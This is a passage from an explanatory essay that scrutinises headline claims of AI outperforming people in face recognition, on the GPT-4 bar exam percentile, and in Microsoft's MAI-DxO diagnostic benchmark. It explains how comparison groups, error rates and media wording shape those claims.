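Researchers disagree about whether the test was fair to people. Lu and Tang (2014), in *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace*, argue that the test didn't show human skill at its best, because the workers had to match strangers. In bad light or from an odd angle, people are much better at recognising somebody they know. Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues, in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a survey whose authors include the benchmark's makers, think that people had an "unfair advantage", because many of the photographs show celebrities whom the workers had seen before. Each side could be right about different photographs, since the news features both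 famous and obscure people, but the overall score doesn't separate the two groups.

The survey also corrects the score of the software Kumar's team was testing. The software failed to find a face in 53 of the pairs, and the team assumed it would have done about as well on those as on the rest. The benchmark's rules count a missing answer as wrong, which lowers the team's best score from 85.29% to 84.52%.

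### The systems that passed the human score

Lu and Tang's own system, GaussianFace, scored 98.52% later in 2014. It was the first to beat the human score for cropped faces but still fell below the score for full photographs. In 2015, systems from two companies passed both human scores. *Naive-Deep Face Recognition* (Zhou, Cao and Yin, 2015) reported 99.50% for a system from the Chinese company Megvii, and *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) reported 99.63% for one from Google.

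| Who or what judged the pairs | Accuracy | Wrong answers out of 6,000 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| People, face hidden | 94.27% | 344 |
| DeepFace | 97.35% | 159 |
| People, face only | 97.53% | 148 |
| GaussianFace | 98.52% | 89 |
| People, full photograph | 99.20% | 48 |
| Megvii | 99.50% | 30 |
| FaceNet | 99.63% | 22 |

By the time Gollub's list appeared, software had beaten people on this test. Lu and Tang warned that this "may only be symbolically significant". Scores also had little room to improve. FaceNet rejected 13 pairs labeled as the same person, but five of those labels were wrong, and Zhou and colleagues estimated the highest realistic score at about 99.7%.

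Both companies also ran harder tests, but their results rarely appear beside the famous ones. Megvii tried its system on Chinese identity photographs, where the two pictures of a person could be years apart. A security check has to keep impostors out, so the company set the threshold to accept only one in 100,000 pairs of different people. At that setting, the system recognised 66% of the pairs that showed the same person. Zhou and colleagues concluded that their "beyond human" system "does not really work as it seems". They gave the pairs it got wrong to people, who judged 90% of them correctly. That comparison favours people because it leaves out any pairs that the software got right and people would have got wrong. The second look in Bangalore was similarly limited to cases where Watson and the tumour board differed.

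Google tested FaceNet on about a million of its own photographs. The version that scored 99.63% on the benchmark accepted 87.9% of the pairs showing the same person, at a threshold that seems to have also accepted one in 1,000 pairs showing different people. Some of the 12% of same-person pairs it rejected may be labelling errors. In one experiment, the system accepted 86.4% of same-person pairs when the face images were 256 pixels square and 37.8% when they were 40 pixels square. A face in the background of a security video can easily be that small.

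The makers of Labeled Faces in the Wild came to worry about how companies were using scores on it. Their website points out that the collection has relatively few women, very few children or people over 80, and hardly anyone from many ethnic groups. Poor lighting and extreme angles are also uncommon. They say they published it to help researchers, "not to provide a thorough vetting of commercial algorithms before deployment". The site also links to a harder version, whose makers object that almost all the different-person pairs in the original are easy. Two people picked at random seldom look alike, but an impostor would look for a victim who resembles him. The harder version replaces the random pairs with 3,000 pairs of lookalikes.

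### Forensic examiners against four algorithms

Online workers are a weak human baseline for a job that professionals do. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) tested 184 people from five groups in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*. Forensic examiners compare faces for court cases, and reviewers make faster comparisons to produce leads for the police. Super-recognisers have an unusual natural talent for recognising faces. Fingerprint examiners and students served as controls.

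Everyone judged the same 20 pairs of face images, 12 of the same person and 8 of different people. The students did the test in one sitting. The others had three months, and the examiners and reviewers could use their laboratories' usual tools. Participants rated each pair from +3 (strong support for the same person) to −3 (strong support for different people).

The metric was the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, with a tie counting as half:

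AUC = P(same > different) + ½ P(same = different)

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC of 0.96 doesn't mean 96% of the answers were right. Somebody who rated every same-person pair +3 and every different-person pair +2 would have a perfect AUC despite calling all 20 pairs a match.

| Group | People | Median AUC | Closest algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic examiners | 57 | 0.93 | second 2017 algorithm, 0.96 |
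| Reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | first 2017 algorithm, 0.85 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | first 2017 algorithm, 0.85 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 2016 algorithm, 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | 2015 algorithm, 0.68 |

In two years, algorithms went from the level of a typical student to slightly above that of a typical examiner. The test had 12 pairs of one kind and 8 of the other, which gives 96 possible comparisons between them, so the difference between 0.96 and 0.93 is about three comparisons. The best algorithm did better than most of the face specialists, but not better than the top 35% of examiners. Scores within each specialist group ranged from below the median student's to perfect.

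The highest scores came from combining people with software. When Phillips and colleagues averaged one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores, the median AUC was 1.0, higher than for two examiners combined. Averaging ten students' ratings also raised the score, from 0.68 for one student to 0.88, which supports the suspicion that the averaged Mechanical Turk score overstates how well an individual worker performs.

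The team had chosen the 20 pairs because they were hard both for people and for algorithms from 2006. This selection probably made the human scores lower than they would be on ordinary photographs, and it could have lowered the new algorithms' scores too. All the photographs showed faces roughly from the front and were taken with a good camera at one university. Phillips and colleagues wanted further tests with poor images, video and a wider range of people. Three of them were named as inventors on a patent application covering parts of the two 2017 algorithms.

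Algorithms have improved since 2017, so the best current ones would probably beat the typical examiner by more. Good evidence now supports the claim that software is better than most people, including most trained ones, at deciding whether two clear, frontal photographs of unfamiliar faces show the same person.

### From one comparison to 10,000

All the tests so far measure verification, in which the system compares two images and decides whether they show the same person. A phone does this when it checks whether a face is its owner's. In identification, the system compares one image with a gallery of known people and decides which of them it shows, if any. Police do this when they search mugshots for a suspect. The benchmark's makers warn on their website that identification performance is very difficult to predict from verification performance.

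The main reason is that every extra face in the gallery is another chance to make a mistake. If f is the chance that the system wrongly matches two different people, and N is the number of people in the gallery, then a search for somebody who isn't there produces, on average, N × f false matches. With f = 0.1% and N = 10,000, that is

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 false matches.

If a system with a false match rate of 0.1% compares a face with 10,000 photos of other people, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. This calculation treats the comparisons as independent, which is a simplification. The same system could be excellent at unlocking phones but useless for this search. For only one search in 1,000 to produce a false match, the rate would have to be about one in 10 million per comparison.

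Labeled Faces in the Wild has only 3,000 different-person pairs, far too few to show whether a system is accurate enough to search 10,000 faces. A system whose actual false match rate is 0.1% has about a one in 20 chance of getting all 3,000 right, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how it would perform in such a search.

A developer can reduce false matches by raising the threshold, but the system will then miss more of the people it should find. With the false match rate set to one in 100,000, Megvii's system missed a third of the true pairs, and it would still produce a false match in roughly one search in ten against a gallery of 10,000.

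### What NIST's tests show

NIST runs the best-known public tests of identification. In 2019, it reported that the most accurate algorithms failed to put the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches of a 12-million-person gallery, when the person was in the gallery and the portraits were good. Most of the remaining errors involved ageing, facial injuries or poor images.

That 0.1% measures how often the system fails to find somebody who is there, unlike the false match rate above. A system that always returns its best guess can do well on this measure and still name an innocent person whenever the suspect is absent. NIST also reported that in at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but the score was too weak to separate true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide. A headline could truthfully report either that the software missed one person in 1,000 or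 that a human had to decide on at least one image in 20.

By 2024 the best systems did well even when NIST counted false matches. An algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people in the gallery, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). NIST set the threshold so that only one in 1,000 searches for people outside the gallery produced a false match. In a gallery of 12 million, this would require a false match rate of about one in 12 billion per comparison. The trade site restated the result as correctly identifying people "99.85 percent of the time", which leaves out the false matches and the fact that the percentage covers only people in the gallery.

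In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a company that sells face recognition to governments, announced that it had come first in most parts of NIST's newest test, including searches of 12 million mugshots. On visa and border photographs, its new entry made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry. NIST measured the results, but the company chose which ones to announce. A 40% reduction could be a fall from 1% to 0.6% or from 0.1% to 0.06%, so it shows that the technology is still improving but not how many errors remain.

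Software is better than people at searching galleries this large. A person who spent one second on each of 12 million photographs, without sleeping, would need 139 days. But the system often gives a short list of candidates to a person, who may be the weaker part of the process. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* used a test modelled on the work of passport officers who check such lists for identity fraud. Students got 46% right, forensic examiners 69% and seven super-recognisers 76%. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance.

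These results do not show that software beats people in every setting. In mugshots and visa photographs, the person faces the camera. A face in a crowd may be small, blurred or half turned away, and a friend might still recognise the person by their hair, clothes or walk. Neither NIST's searches nor the examiners' test compares software with people on that task.

### Two error rates from the London police trials

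People often quote two very different error rates for the trials of live face recognition that London's Metropolitan Police held in the late 2010s. Cameras scanned people in public places, and the system raised an alert when a face seemed to match somebody on a list of wanted people. Critics reported that 81% of the alerts were wrong. The police replied that the system made about one error for every 1,000 faces scanned.

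Error rates of one in 1,000 and 81% can both be true, because the first is the share of scanned faces that trigger a false alert and the second is the share of alerts that are false. If the cameras scan 100,000 faces, one error per 1,000 gives 100 false alerts. If those are 81% of all alerts, there are about 123 alerts, of which 23 are correct.

| Question | Errors | Denominator | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
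| How often is an alert wrong? | 100 | 123 alerts | 81% |
| How often does scanning a face cause a false alert? | 100 | 100,000 faces | 0.1% |

The 81% matters more to an officer deciding whether to stop somebody, because the officer sees only the people who have set off an alert. The 0.1% is more useful to a passer-by wondering how likely the system is to pick him out by mistake. It is also a better measure of the software because, as in medical screening, the share of wrong alerts depends on how many of the people scanned are on the list. If ten times as many wanted people had come by, the same system would have raised about 230 correct alerts and still 100 false ones, so only 30% of its alerts would have been wrong.

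The police's 0.1% is the rate of false matches per face, after the system has compared that face with everyone on the list. If the list had 2,000 people, this would mean about one false match in 2 million comparisons, a much stricter standard than 0.1% per comparison. But a rate of 0.1% per face can still mean many mistaken alerts when a camera scans a busy street every day.

Neither figure includes the wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert. The trials are also too old to describe the software that police use now. Judging a current system would require the number of faces scanned, the number of alerts, the number of correct alerts and the share of people on the watchlist that the system misses, all from the same deployments. Police can measure that share by adding volunteers to the watchlist and sending them past the cameras.

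## GPT-4 and the bar exam: top 10% of whom?

In March 2023 OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 and announced that it had passed a simulated bar exam with "a score around the top 10% of test takers". Most US states require people to pass a bar exam before they can practise law. Unlike the claims about Watson and lung cancer, this one came from a documented test, and the claim that GPT-4 passed has held up well. The top 10% claim is much weaker because the ranking depends on which test takers GPT-4 is compared with.

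AI models have improved a great deal since then, so GPT-4's rank in 2023 is no guide to how newer models would do on a bar exam. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on four Indian legal exams with fixed answers, although it mostly fell short of the human scores on written papers. In a Stanford study, 16 law professors answered 40 questions about contract law and then graded answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the AI's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons, according to Toohey's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (2026). According to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, the best models of October 2026 score above 88% on LegalBench, a benchmark of legal reasoning tasks.

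### A score of 297 out of 400

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many states share, is worth 400 points. Half come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from written work: six essay questions and two longer tasks, such as drafting a memo from a file of documents. For *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 every part. It got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with about 68% for the average human candidate, and its written answers averaged 4.2 out of 6. It scored 297 points in total, 157 for multiple choice and 140 for written work. OpenAI reports 298. Pass marks range from 260 to 273, so either score is enough to pass in every state that uses the exam.

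This was a big improvement in a few months. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022) found that an earlier OpenAI model scored about 17 percentage points below human candidates on the multiple-choice questions and did not pass.

Two of the four researchers on the GPT-4 study worked for Casetext, which was selling a legal assistant built on GPT-4, as LawNext (2023) reported. But the team published the model's written answers so that others could judge them, and OpenAI checked that the test questions weren't in the training data. The researchers did help GPT-4 with the format by giving it the parts of each essay question one at a time and lightly editing the wording.

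### Where the 90th percentile came from

A percentile is the share of a reference group that scored lower. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) puts GPT-4's bar exam score at about the 90th percentile. An appendix lists sources for the percentiles on other exams, but none for the bar exam. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles.

The figure probably comes from a footnote in the March 2023 draft of Katz and colleagues' paper. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, quotes the footnote, which refers to an online chart "from a recent exam administration" and describes GPT-4's score as "approaching the 90th percentile". The chart was for Illinois's February 2019 exam, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). Since Katz's team had run the exam for OpenAI, the company probably got the rank from them. Fast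 Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* suggests instead that OpenAI may have calculated it itself.

OpenAI's report also uses "around the top 10%" in its abstract but "in the top 10%" in its introduction. On the February chart, 298 points is at roughly the 89th percentile, so the second wording is slightly wrong even for the comparison group most favorable to GPT-4.

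### The same score in four groups

States hold the exam in July and February, and many people who fail in July try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates, or 60%, had taken the exam before. Martínez puts the national share of repeat takers in July at about 23%. Repeat takers tend to score lower, which lowers February scores overall. On the Illinois charts, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

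Martínez, who had a Harvard law degree and was a doctoral student at MIT, worked out how scores would rank in four groups. These are some of his results, as percentiles:

| Reference group | 270 points | 280 points | 290 points | 300 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 58 | 73 | 85 | 90 |
| July candidates | 37 | 48 | 59 | 70 |
| First-time candidates | 31 | 41 | 53 | 64 |
| First-timers who passed | 0 | 15 | 31 | 48 |

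GPT-4's score of 298 put it at about the 68th percentile of July candidates, the 62nd of first-timers and the 45th of those who passed. Martínez's abstract gives the last figure as about the 48th, but his table lists that percentile for a score of 300, so 45th is probably more accurate.

The February and July rows come from Illinois's charts. Nobody publishes the scores of first-timers separately, so Martínez had to estimate them. He assumed that the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Official data give first-timers an average of 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and because examiners scale the written half to match, he doubled this to get an average total of 287.6. He then used New York's pass rate to estimate the standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely the scores are spread:

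σ = (x − μ) / z

Here x is the pass mark, μ is the average score, and z is the point on a standard bell curve below which the share of people equals the exam's failure rate. His table implies a standard deviation (σ) of about 35 points. GPT-4's score was therefore (298 − 287.6) / 35, or about 0.3 standard deviations above average. About 62% of a bell curve lies below that point.

To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, he removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. If F(x) is the share of first-timers who score below x, GPT-4's rank among those who passed is

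(F(298) − F(270)) / (1 − F(270)) = (0.62 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.45.

The estimates for first-timers could easily be wrong by a few points, since they rely on one state's pass rate and an assumed bell curve. The drop of about 20 points between February and July comes directly from the two charts, so it doesn't depend on those assumptions. But the charts cover only Illinois and date from before it adopted the Uniform Bar Exam, when it used a similar but not identical exam.

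The right comparison group depends on the claim. For "test takers" in general, July is better than February because far more people take the exam then. Martínez prefers first-timers or, for a comparison with actual lawyers, people who passed, according to a talk quoted in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*.

### Grading the essays

GPT-4 was much better at multiple choice than at writing. Martínez estimates that its multiple-choice score was at the 86th percentile of July candidates and its written score at the 48th. Among only the people who passed, the same scores were at about the 69th and 15th percentiles.

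The multiple-choice score held up when Martínez ran that half of the exam 50 times. The average was 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. But GPT-4's score varied with the instructions, from 70.9% when he simply asked it to answer each question to 79.5% when he added sample questions with worked answers. Those scores are at the 70th and 95th percentiles for July.

The written score is less certain. In a real exam, trained graders follow detailed guidelines for each question and first mark 30 practice essays blind to make sure they agree on the standard. In the study, a law professor and a lawyer, both on the research team, compared GPT-4's answers with "good" answers published by state bars and decided the marks together. Maryland, which supplied those answers, describes them as neither average nor necessarily perfect and doesn't give their scores, so it is hard to say what mark an equally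 good answer should get.

Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't reproduce the official process. They tried to mark conservatively, and other lawyers who graded samples gave the same or higher marks. There is no direct evidence that the marks were too generous, but OpenAI's results on other writing tests were a reason for caution. GPT-4 scored at about the 54th percentile on the writing section of the GRE, a graduate admissions test, no higher than the previous model. Semafor's *Here's how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English* reported the weak writing results alongside the bar exam figure.

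A small marking error can change GPT-4's rank considerably because many candidates score near the middle. Martínez calculates that if GPT-4 deserved nine points fewer for its written work, its score on the written half would fall from the 48th to the 31st percentile of July candidates. Its total would be 289, at about the 58th percentile.

The same error wouldn't have affected the pass. GPT-4 scored 28 points above the usual pass mark of 270, so it would still have passed in most states if its written score had been 112 instead of 140. Roughly 96% of first-timers score higher than 112 on the written section. Martínez accepts that the marking would have to be "wildly inaccurate" to overturn the pass. The percentile dispute doesn't affect it either, since candidates pass by reaching a fixed score, regardless of who else takes the exam.

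### How the researchers and OpenAI replied

Martínez posted the first version of his paper in May 2023. Two weeks later Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th-percentile figure. They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and had used a chart from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have set back law students' learning. If later candidates were weaker, GPT-4 would rank higher among them, but the two professors had only anecdotal evidence of a decline. Neither reason addresses the objection that the February exam has too many repeat takers.

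They did agree with Martínez that the lack of official score distributions makes any percentile difficult to calculate. They also promised to "correct points of confusion and misunderstanding" in the final version of their paper. That version came out in April 2024 and lists Martínez's paper in its references. Its abstract includes the 297-point score and the pass but no percentile.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have defended its figure in public. It did not immediately respond to Reuters in 2023, and it declined to comment when Tech Brew's *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?* (2024) covered the published critique.

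### From "test takers" to "lawyers"

Most people who take the bar exam aren't lawyers yet. Some early reports described only what the test had measured. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* kept the researchers' hedge. Sloan, reporting for Reuters, wrote that AI could outperform "most law school graduates on the bar exam", which would be fair even with Martínez's lower figures.

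Forbes ran the headline "GPT-4 Beats 90% of Lawyers Trying to Pass the Bar". The headline calls the candidates lawyers, and only its last five words limit the claim to an exam. A reader who forgets those words is left with the claim that GPT-4 is better than 90% of lawyers. TaxProf Blog avoided the problem by writing "aspiring lawyers".

Others extended the claim from the exam to legal work. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Katz's university, announced proof that AI can "perform complex legal tasks on par with or better than humans". Katz told Wilkins, in *How GPT-4 Mastered the Entire Bar Exam, and Why That Matters*, that he didn't really care about the exam except that it contained "some tasks that lawyers do", which GPT-4 did "marginally better". The exam does include such tasks, especially in the written half, but GPT-4 did worst there.

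Among people who passed the exam, the closest group to lawyers in Martínez's data, GPT-4 ranked slightly below the middle. This doesn't show that GPT-4 was an average lawyer, because candidates have little reason to aim for more than a pass, and a lawyer with 20 years in one specialty might do badly on an exam that covers many others. Exam questions may also suit AI better than clients' problems do. *LexRubric* (2026) tested models on Chinese legal tasks, and most of the strong ones scored higher on judicial exam questions than on legal consultation.

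Some articles correcting the 90% figure introduced new errors. Tech Brew described the 297 as GPT-4's multiple-choice score, although that half is worth only 200 points. Fast Company Middle East reported that Martínez had replicated the full 297, but he repeated only the multiple-choice half. JD Journal wrote that July has the higher share of repeat takers, which reverses his argument.

The correction has reached some researchers but not all. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) gives both the original claim and Martínez's 68th and 45th percentiles. In August 2026, more than three years after Martínez first posted his critique, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) still cited Katz and colleagues for the finding that GPT-4 "outperformed 90% of human test-takers", without mentioning February test-takers.

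## Microsoft's "four times more accurate than doctors"

On 30 June 2025 Microsoft announced that its AI system had diagnosed difficult medical cases at "a rate more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". The announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), summarised a detailed study, unlike the 2016 claim that Watson was four times more accurate than nurses. That study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), explains how Microsoft got the scores for the AI and the doctors. The dispute is mostly about the doctors, who had to work without their usual tools, and the cases, which the New England Journal of Medicine had picked because they were hard.

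### Turning 304 case reports into a test

The journal regularly publishes accounts of patients who were difficult to diagnose, each ending with the diagnosis. Nori and colleagues used 304 consecutive cases from 2017 to 2025 to build the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark. In it, a doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a single diagnosis. Many earlier tests gave an AI model the whole case at once.

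A language model called the Gatekeeper has access to the case file and provides only the information the player requests. If the player orders a test that the original patient never had, the model generates a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight and concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis.

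A second model, the Judge, scores the player's diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. The Judge ran on OpenAI's o3, which also powered Microsoft's best-scoring system, so it might have favoured that system's answers. Microsoft's own physicians checked 112 gradings, half of them of human answers, and disagreed with five, four of which they thought were too strict.

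Microsoft tested MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator), which has one language model play five doctors. The first ranks the three most likely diseases, and the second picks the tests that would best distinguish them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the others' work. After a debate, they agree to ask a question, order tests or give a diagnosis. The most accurate version runs several of these panels separately and has another panel choose the final answer.

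The costs below are estimates. They include $300 for each doctor's visit and the price of every test, taken mostly from a large US health system's 2023 price list.

| Who or what made the diagnosis | Cases | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 56 | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, low-cost version | 304 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
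| MAI-DxO, no budget | 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels | 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the lead over the doctors came from o3, which on its own was almost four times as accurate as they were. The low-cost version of Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, added only about one percentage point of accuracy but cut the cost by about 70%.

The highest accuracy and the savings also come from different versions of MAI-DxO. King and Nori give the 85.5% accuracy figure and then report that MAI-DxO had higher accuracy and lower testing costs than physicians. That is true of the low-cost version, but testing with the version that scored 85.5% cost about 2.4 times as much as the physicians' testing.

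### Twenty-one generalists without a search engine

The doctors practised in the US or the UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed their questions to the same Gatekeeper the AI systems used. Microsoft told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, and they had no access to colleagues or textbooks.

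Nori and colleagues didn't let the doctors search the web because they could have found the original cases and their answers there. Search engines also show AI-written summaries, which would have made the human baseline partly a test of AI. The doctors had no time limit on a case, but Microsoft asked them to complete as many as they could. They averaged 36 cases each at 11.8 minutes per case, about seven hours of work. The best doctor got 41% right.

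The doctors saw only the 56 newest cases, from 2024 and 2025, whereas MAI-DxO's headline scores cover all 304. King and Nori's post inaccurately describes these as "the same tasks", but the mismatch doesn't seem to have helped the system. According to an appendix to the study, MAI-DxO scored 83.9% on the 56 cases alone, or 47 correct diagnoses, which is 4.2 times the doctors' average.

Microsoft's developers did not look at those 56 cases while designing the system, and the journal published most of them after the models' training data ended, so the system is unlikely to have done well by remembering the answers. But with only 56 cases, the 95% Wilson interval for the 83.9% runs from 72% to 91%. The doctors' 764 diagnoses were not independent, because they covered the same 56 cases.

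### Why "four times" needs a hard test

A system can be four times as accurate as doctors only if the doctors are right 25% of the time or less. If they are right 95% of the time, a perfect system is only 1.05 times as accurate.

An AI that scores 80% against doctors' 20% is four times as accurate, makes a quarter as many mistakes, and gets 60 more patients right in every 100. An AI that scores 99% against doctors' 95% is only 1.04 times as accurate and gets only four more patients right in every 100, but it makes a fifth as many mistakes, so it removes a larger share of the doctors' errors than the first AI does. A reader can work all this out from the two scores, but not from "four times" alone.

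The doctors' low score also reflects the choice of cases. Some had common diagnoses, such as Covid-19 pneumonia, but the journal selects its cases for difficulty and teaching value. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO would find a disease in somebody who didn't have one, or tell whether its lead would hold for everyday conditions.

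Suppose 1,000 people come to a clinic feeling tired, and 10 of them have a serious disease. If the system finds eight of the 10 and the doctor finds two, the system is four times as accurate on a test of only those 10 patients. But suppose the system also wrongly diagnoses a serious disease in 10% of the other 990, and the doctor does so in 1%. The doctor then correctly assesses about 982 of the 1,000 people, and the system about 899. MAI-DxO may raise far fewer false alarms than this, but the benchmark doesn't measure them.

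### From the abstract to Wired and Slashdot

The study's abstract compares MAI-DxO with "generalist physicians" on "diagnostically challenging" cases, and a section near the end describes the study's limits. King and Nori also say the cases were difficult, but they call the doctors "experienced physicians" and later "experts", without mentioning that all were generalists. Near the end of their post, they warn that MAI-DxO needs testing on everyday conditions and that the doctors had no colleagues, textbooks or generative AI. They don't mention that search engines were banned or that none of the patients were healthy. They also use MAI-DxO's higher score, so "four times" in the abstract became "more than four times".

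Wired reported in its headline that the system had "diagnosed patients 4 times more accurately than human doctors". The wording and the opening of the article reappear in a video post, Let's Play Index's *Microsoft says it's new AI system diagnosed patients 4 times more accurately*. But MAI-DxO had diagnosed written cases, not patients, and the doctors in the comparison were generalists. The opening names the source of the 304 cases. It also describes MAI-DxO as querying models from several companies in a way that loosely mimics a group of experts, but in the version that scored 85.5%, o3 played all the experts.

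Slashdot linked to the Wired article under the headline *Microsoft's New AI Tool Outperforms Doctors 4-to-1 in Diagnostic Accuracy*. Its summary attributes the result to company research but mentions none of the restrictions on the doctors. Commenters supplied some of the missing qualifiers. One pointed out that no actual patients had been diagnosed, and another compared the doctors' 20% to the score that people who can do everyday arithmetic might get on a book of mathematical puzzles. Several were convinced that the models had trained on the test cases, but the result on the 56 newest cases makes that unlikely.

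Fortune (2025) wrongly reported that MAI-DxO was "trained using" the US medical licensing exam. Microsoft's post discusses that exam only as an older, easier way of testing AI. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* was more careful, explaining that the doctors were all generalists and had worked without search engines, specialists, colleagues, textbooks or AI.

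In June 2026, Space Daily's *Microsoft's experimental AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly solved up to 85.5%* (2026) presented the year-old result as coming from "a new diagnostic benchmark", though its headline kept "under benchmark conditions". Microsoft's wording became more cautious. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* says only that MAI-DxO was more accurate than "the physician cohort we tested against".

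### Was the comparison fair?

The best argument for Microsoft's comparison is that a generalist is the first doctor most patients see and, in a remote clinic, may be the only one. If the clinic also has poor access to reference works, the test conditions are fairly close to real ones. The doctors and MAI-DxO started with the same few sentences and could ask for the same information, and even the best of the 21 doctors scored about half as high as MAI-DxO.

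In practice, a generalist would normally refer such a patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues concede this and ask whether AI should be compared with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams. King and Nori defend the restrictions as a fair way to measure "raw human performance". But taking away doctors' books removes something they rely on in their work, while the model still has what it learned from a huge amount of medical writing in training.

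Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, reject the idea of a contest between the two. They want developers to build technology that makes good doctors better, and clinicians to have a structured way of working with industry. To test whether a tool makes doctors better, researchers would have to compare doctors who use it with doctors who don't, as Suwanvecho and colleagues had suggested for Watson. Microsoft's study had no group of doctors using its system. The study is good evidence that the system could outperform generalists working from memory on hard written cases, which is a narrower claim than being better than doctors.

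### How the gap changed in 2026

On 22 October 2026 the journal Science published a new version of the study, and Microsoft announced it in the post *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). This time some of the doctors' scores came from tests that allowed textbooks and online references. Microsoft also added a set of more typical cases from an emergency department. The scores below are from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), and the last two columns are calculated from them.

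| Cases and conditions | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Ratio of accuracy | Doctors' errors for each MAI-DxO error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cases, doctors without references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Complex cases, doctors with references | 83% | 36% | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Emergency department cases | 80% | 47% | 1.7 | 2.7 |

MAI-DxO scored about the same throughout, but the ratio fell by more than half because the doctors did better. References raised the doctors' score on the complex cases by 14 points, so the ban on them explained some of the original gap, but less than half. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO still got 33 more right in every 100, which is a large lead even though "1.7 times" sounds much less impressive than "four times". The new study again compared the system with individual physicians, not specialist teams.

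News organisations now had several multiples to choose from. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) used "more than twice as accurate as general physicians", which matches the fairer comparison. Revell (2026) used the same multiple in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, and the headline specifies both the kind of doctor and the kind of case. The Indian news site Ummid used the larger number in *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), although its first sentence limits the claim to generalists and controlled tests.

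A Korean report, 박's *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), gives all three ratios correctly in the text, apart from rounding the first down to 3.7. But its subheading applies the 3.7 to emergencies as well as rare diseases, which more than doubles the true ratio for emergencies. The headline of International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) ends with "Than Real Doctors", and only the summary mentions that the doctors were generalists and the test was a simulation. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) mentions the simulation in its headline, but not that the doctors were generalists.

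Another study in Science, from April 2026, used the records of real emergency patients. Researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI reasoning model at three points between a patient's arrival and admission to hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

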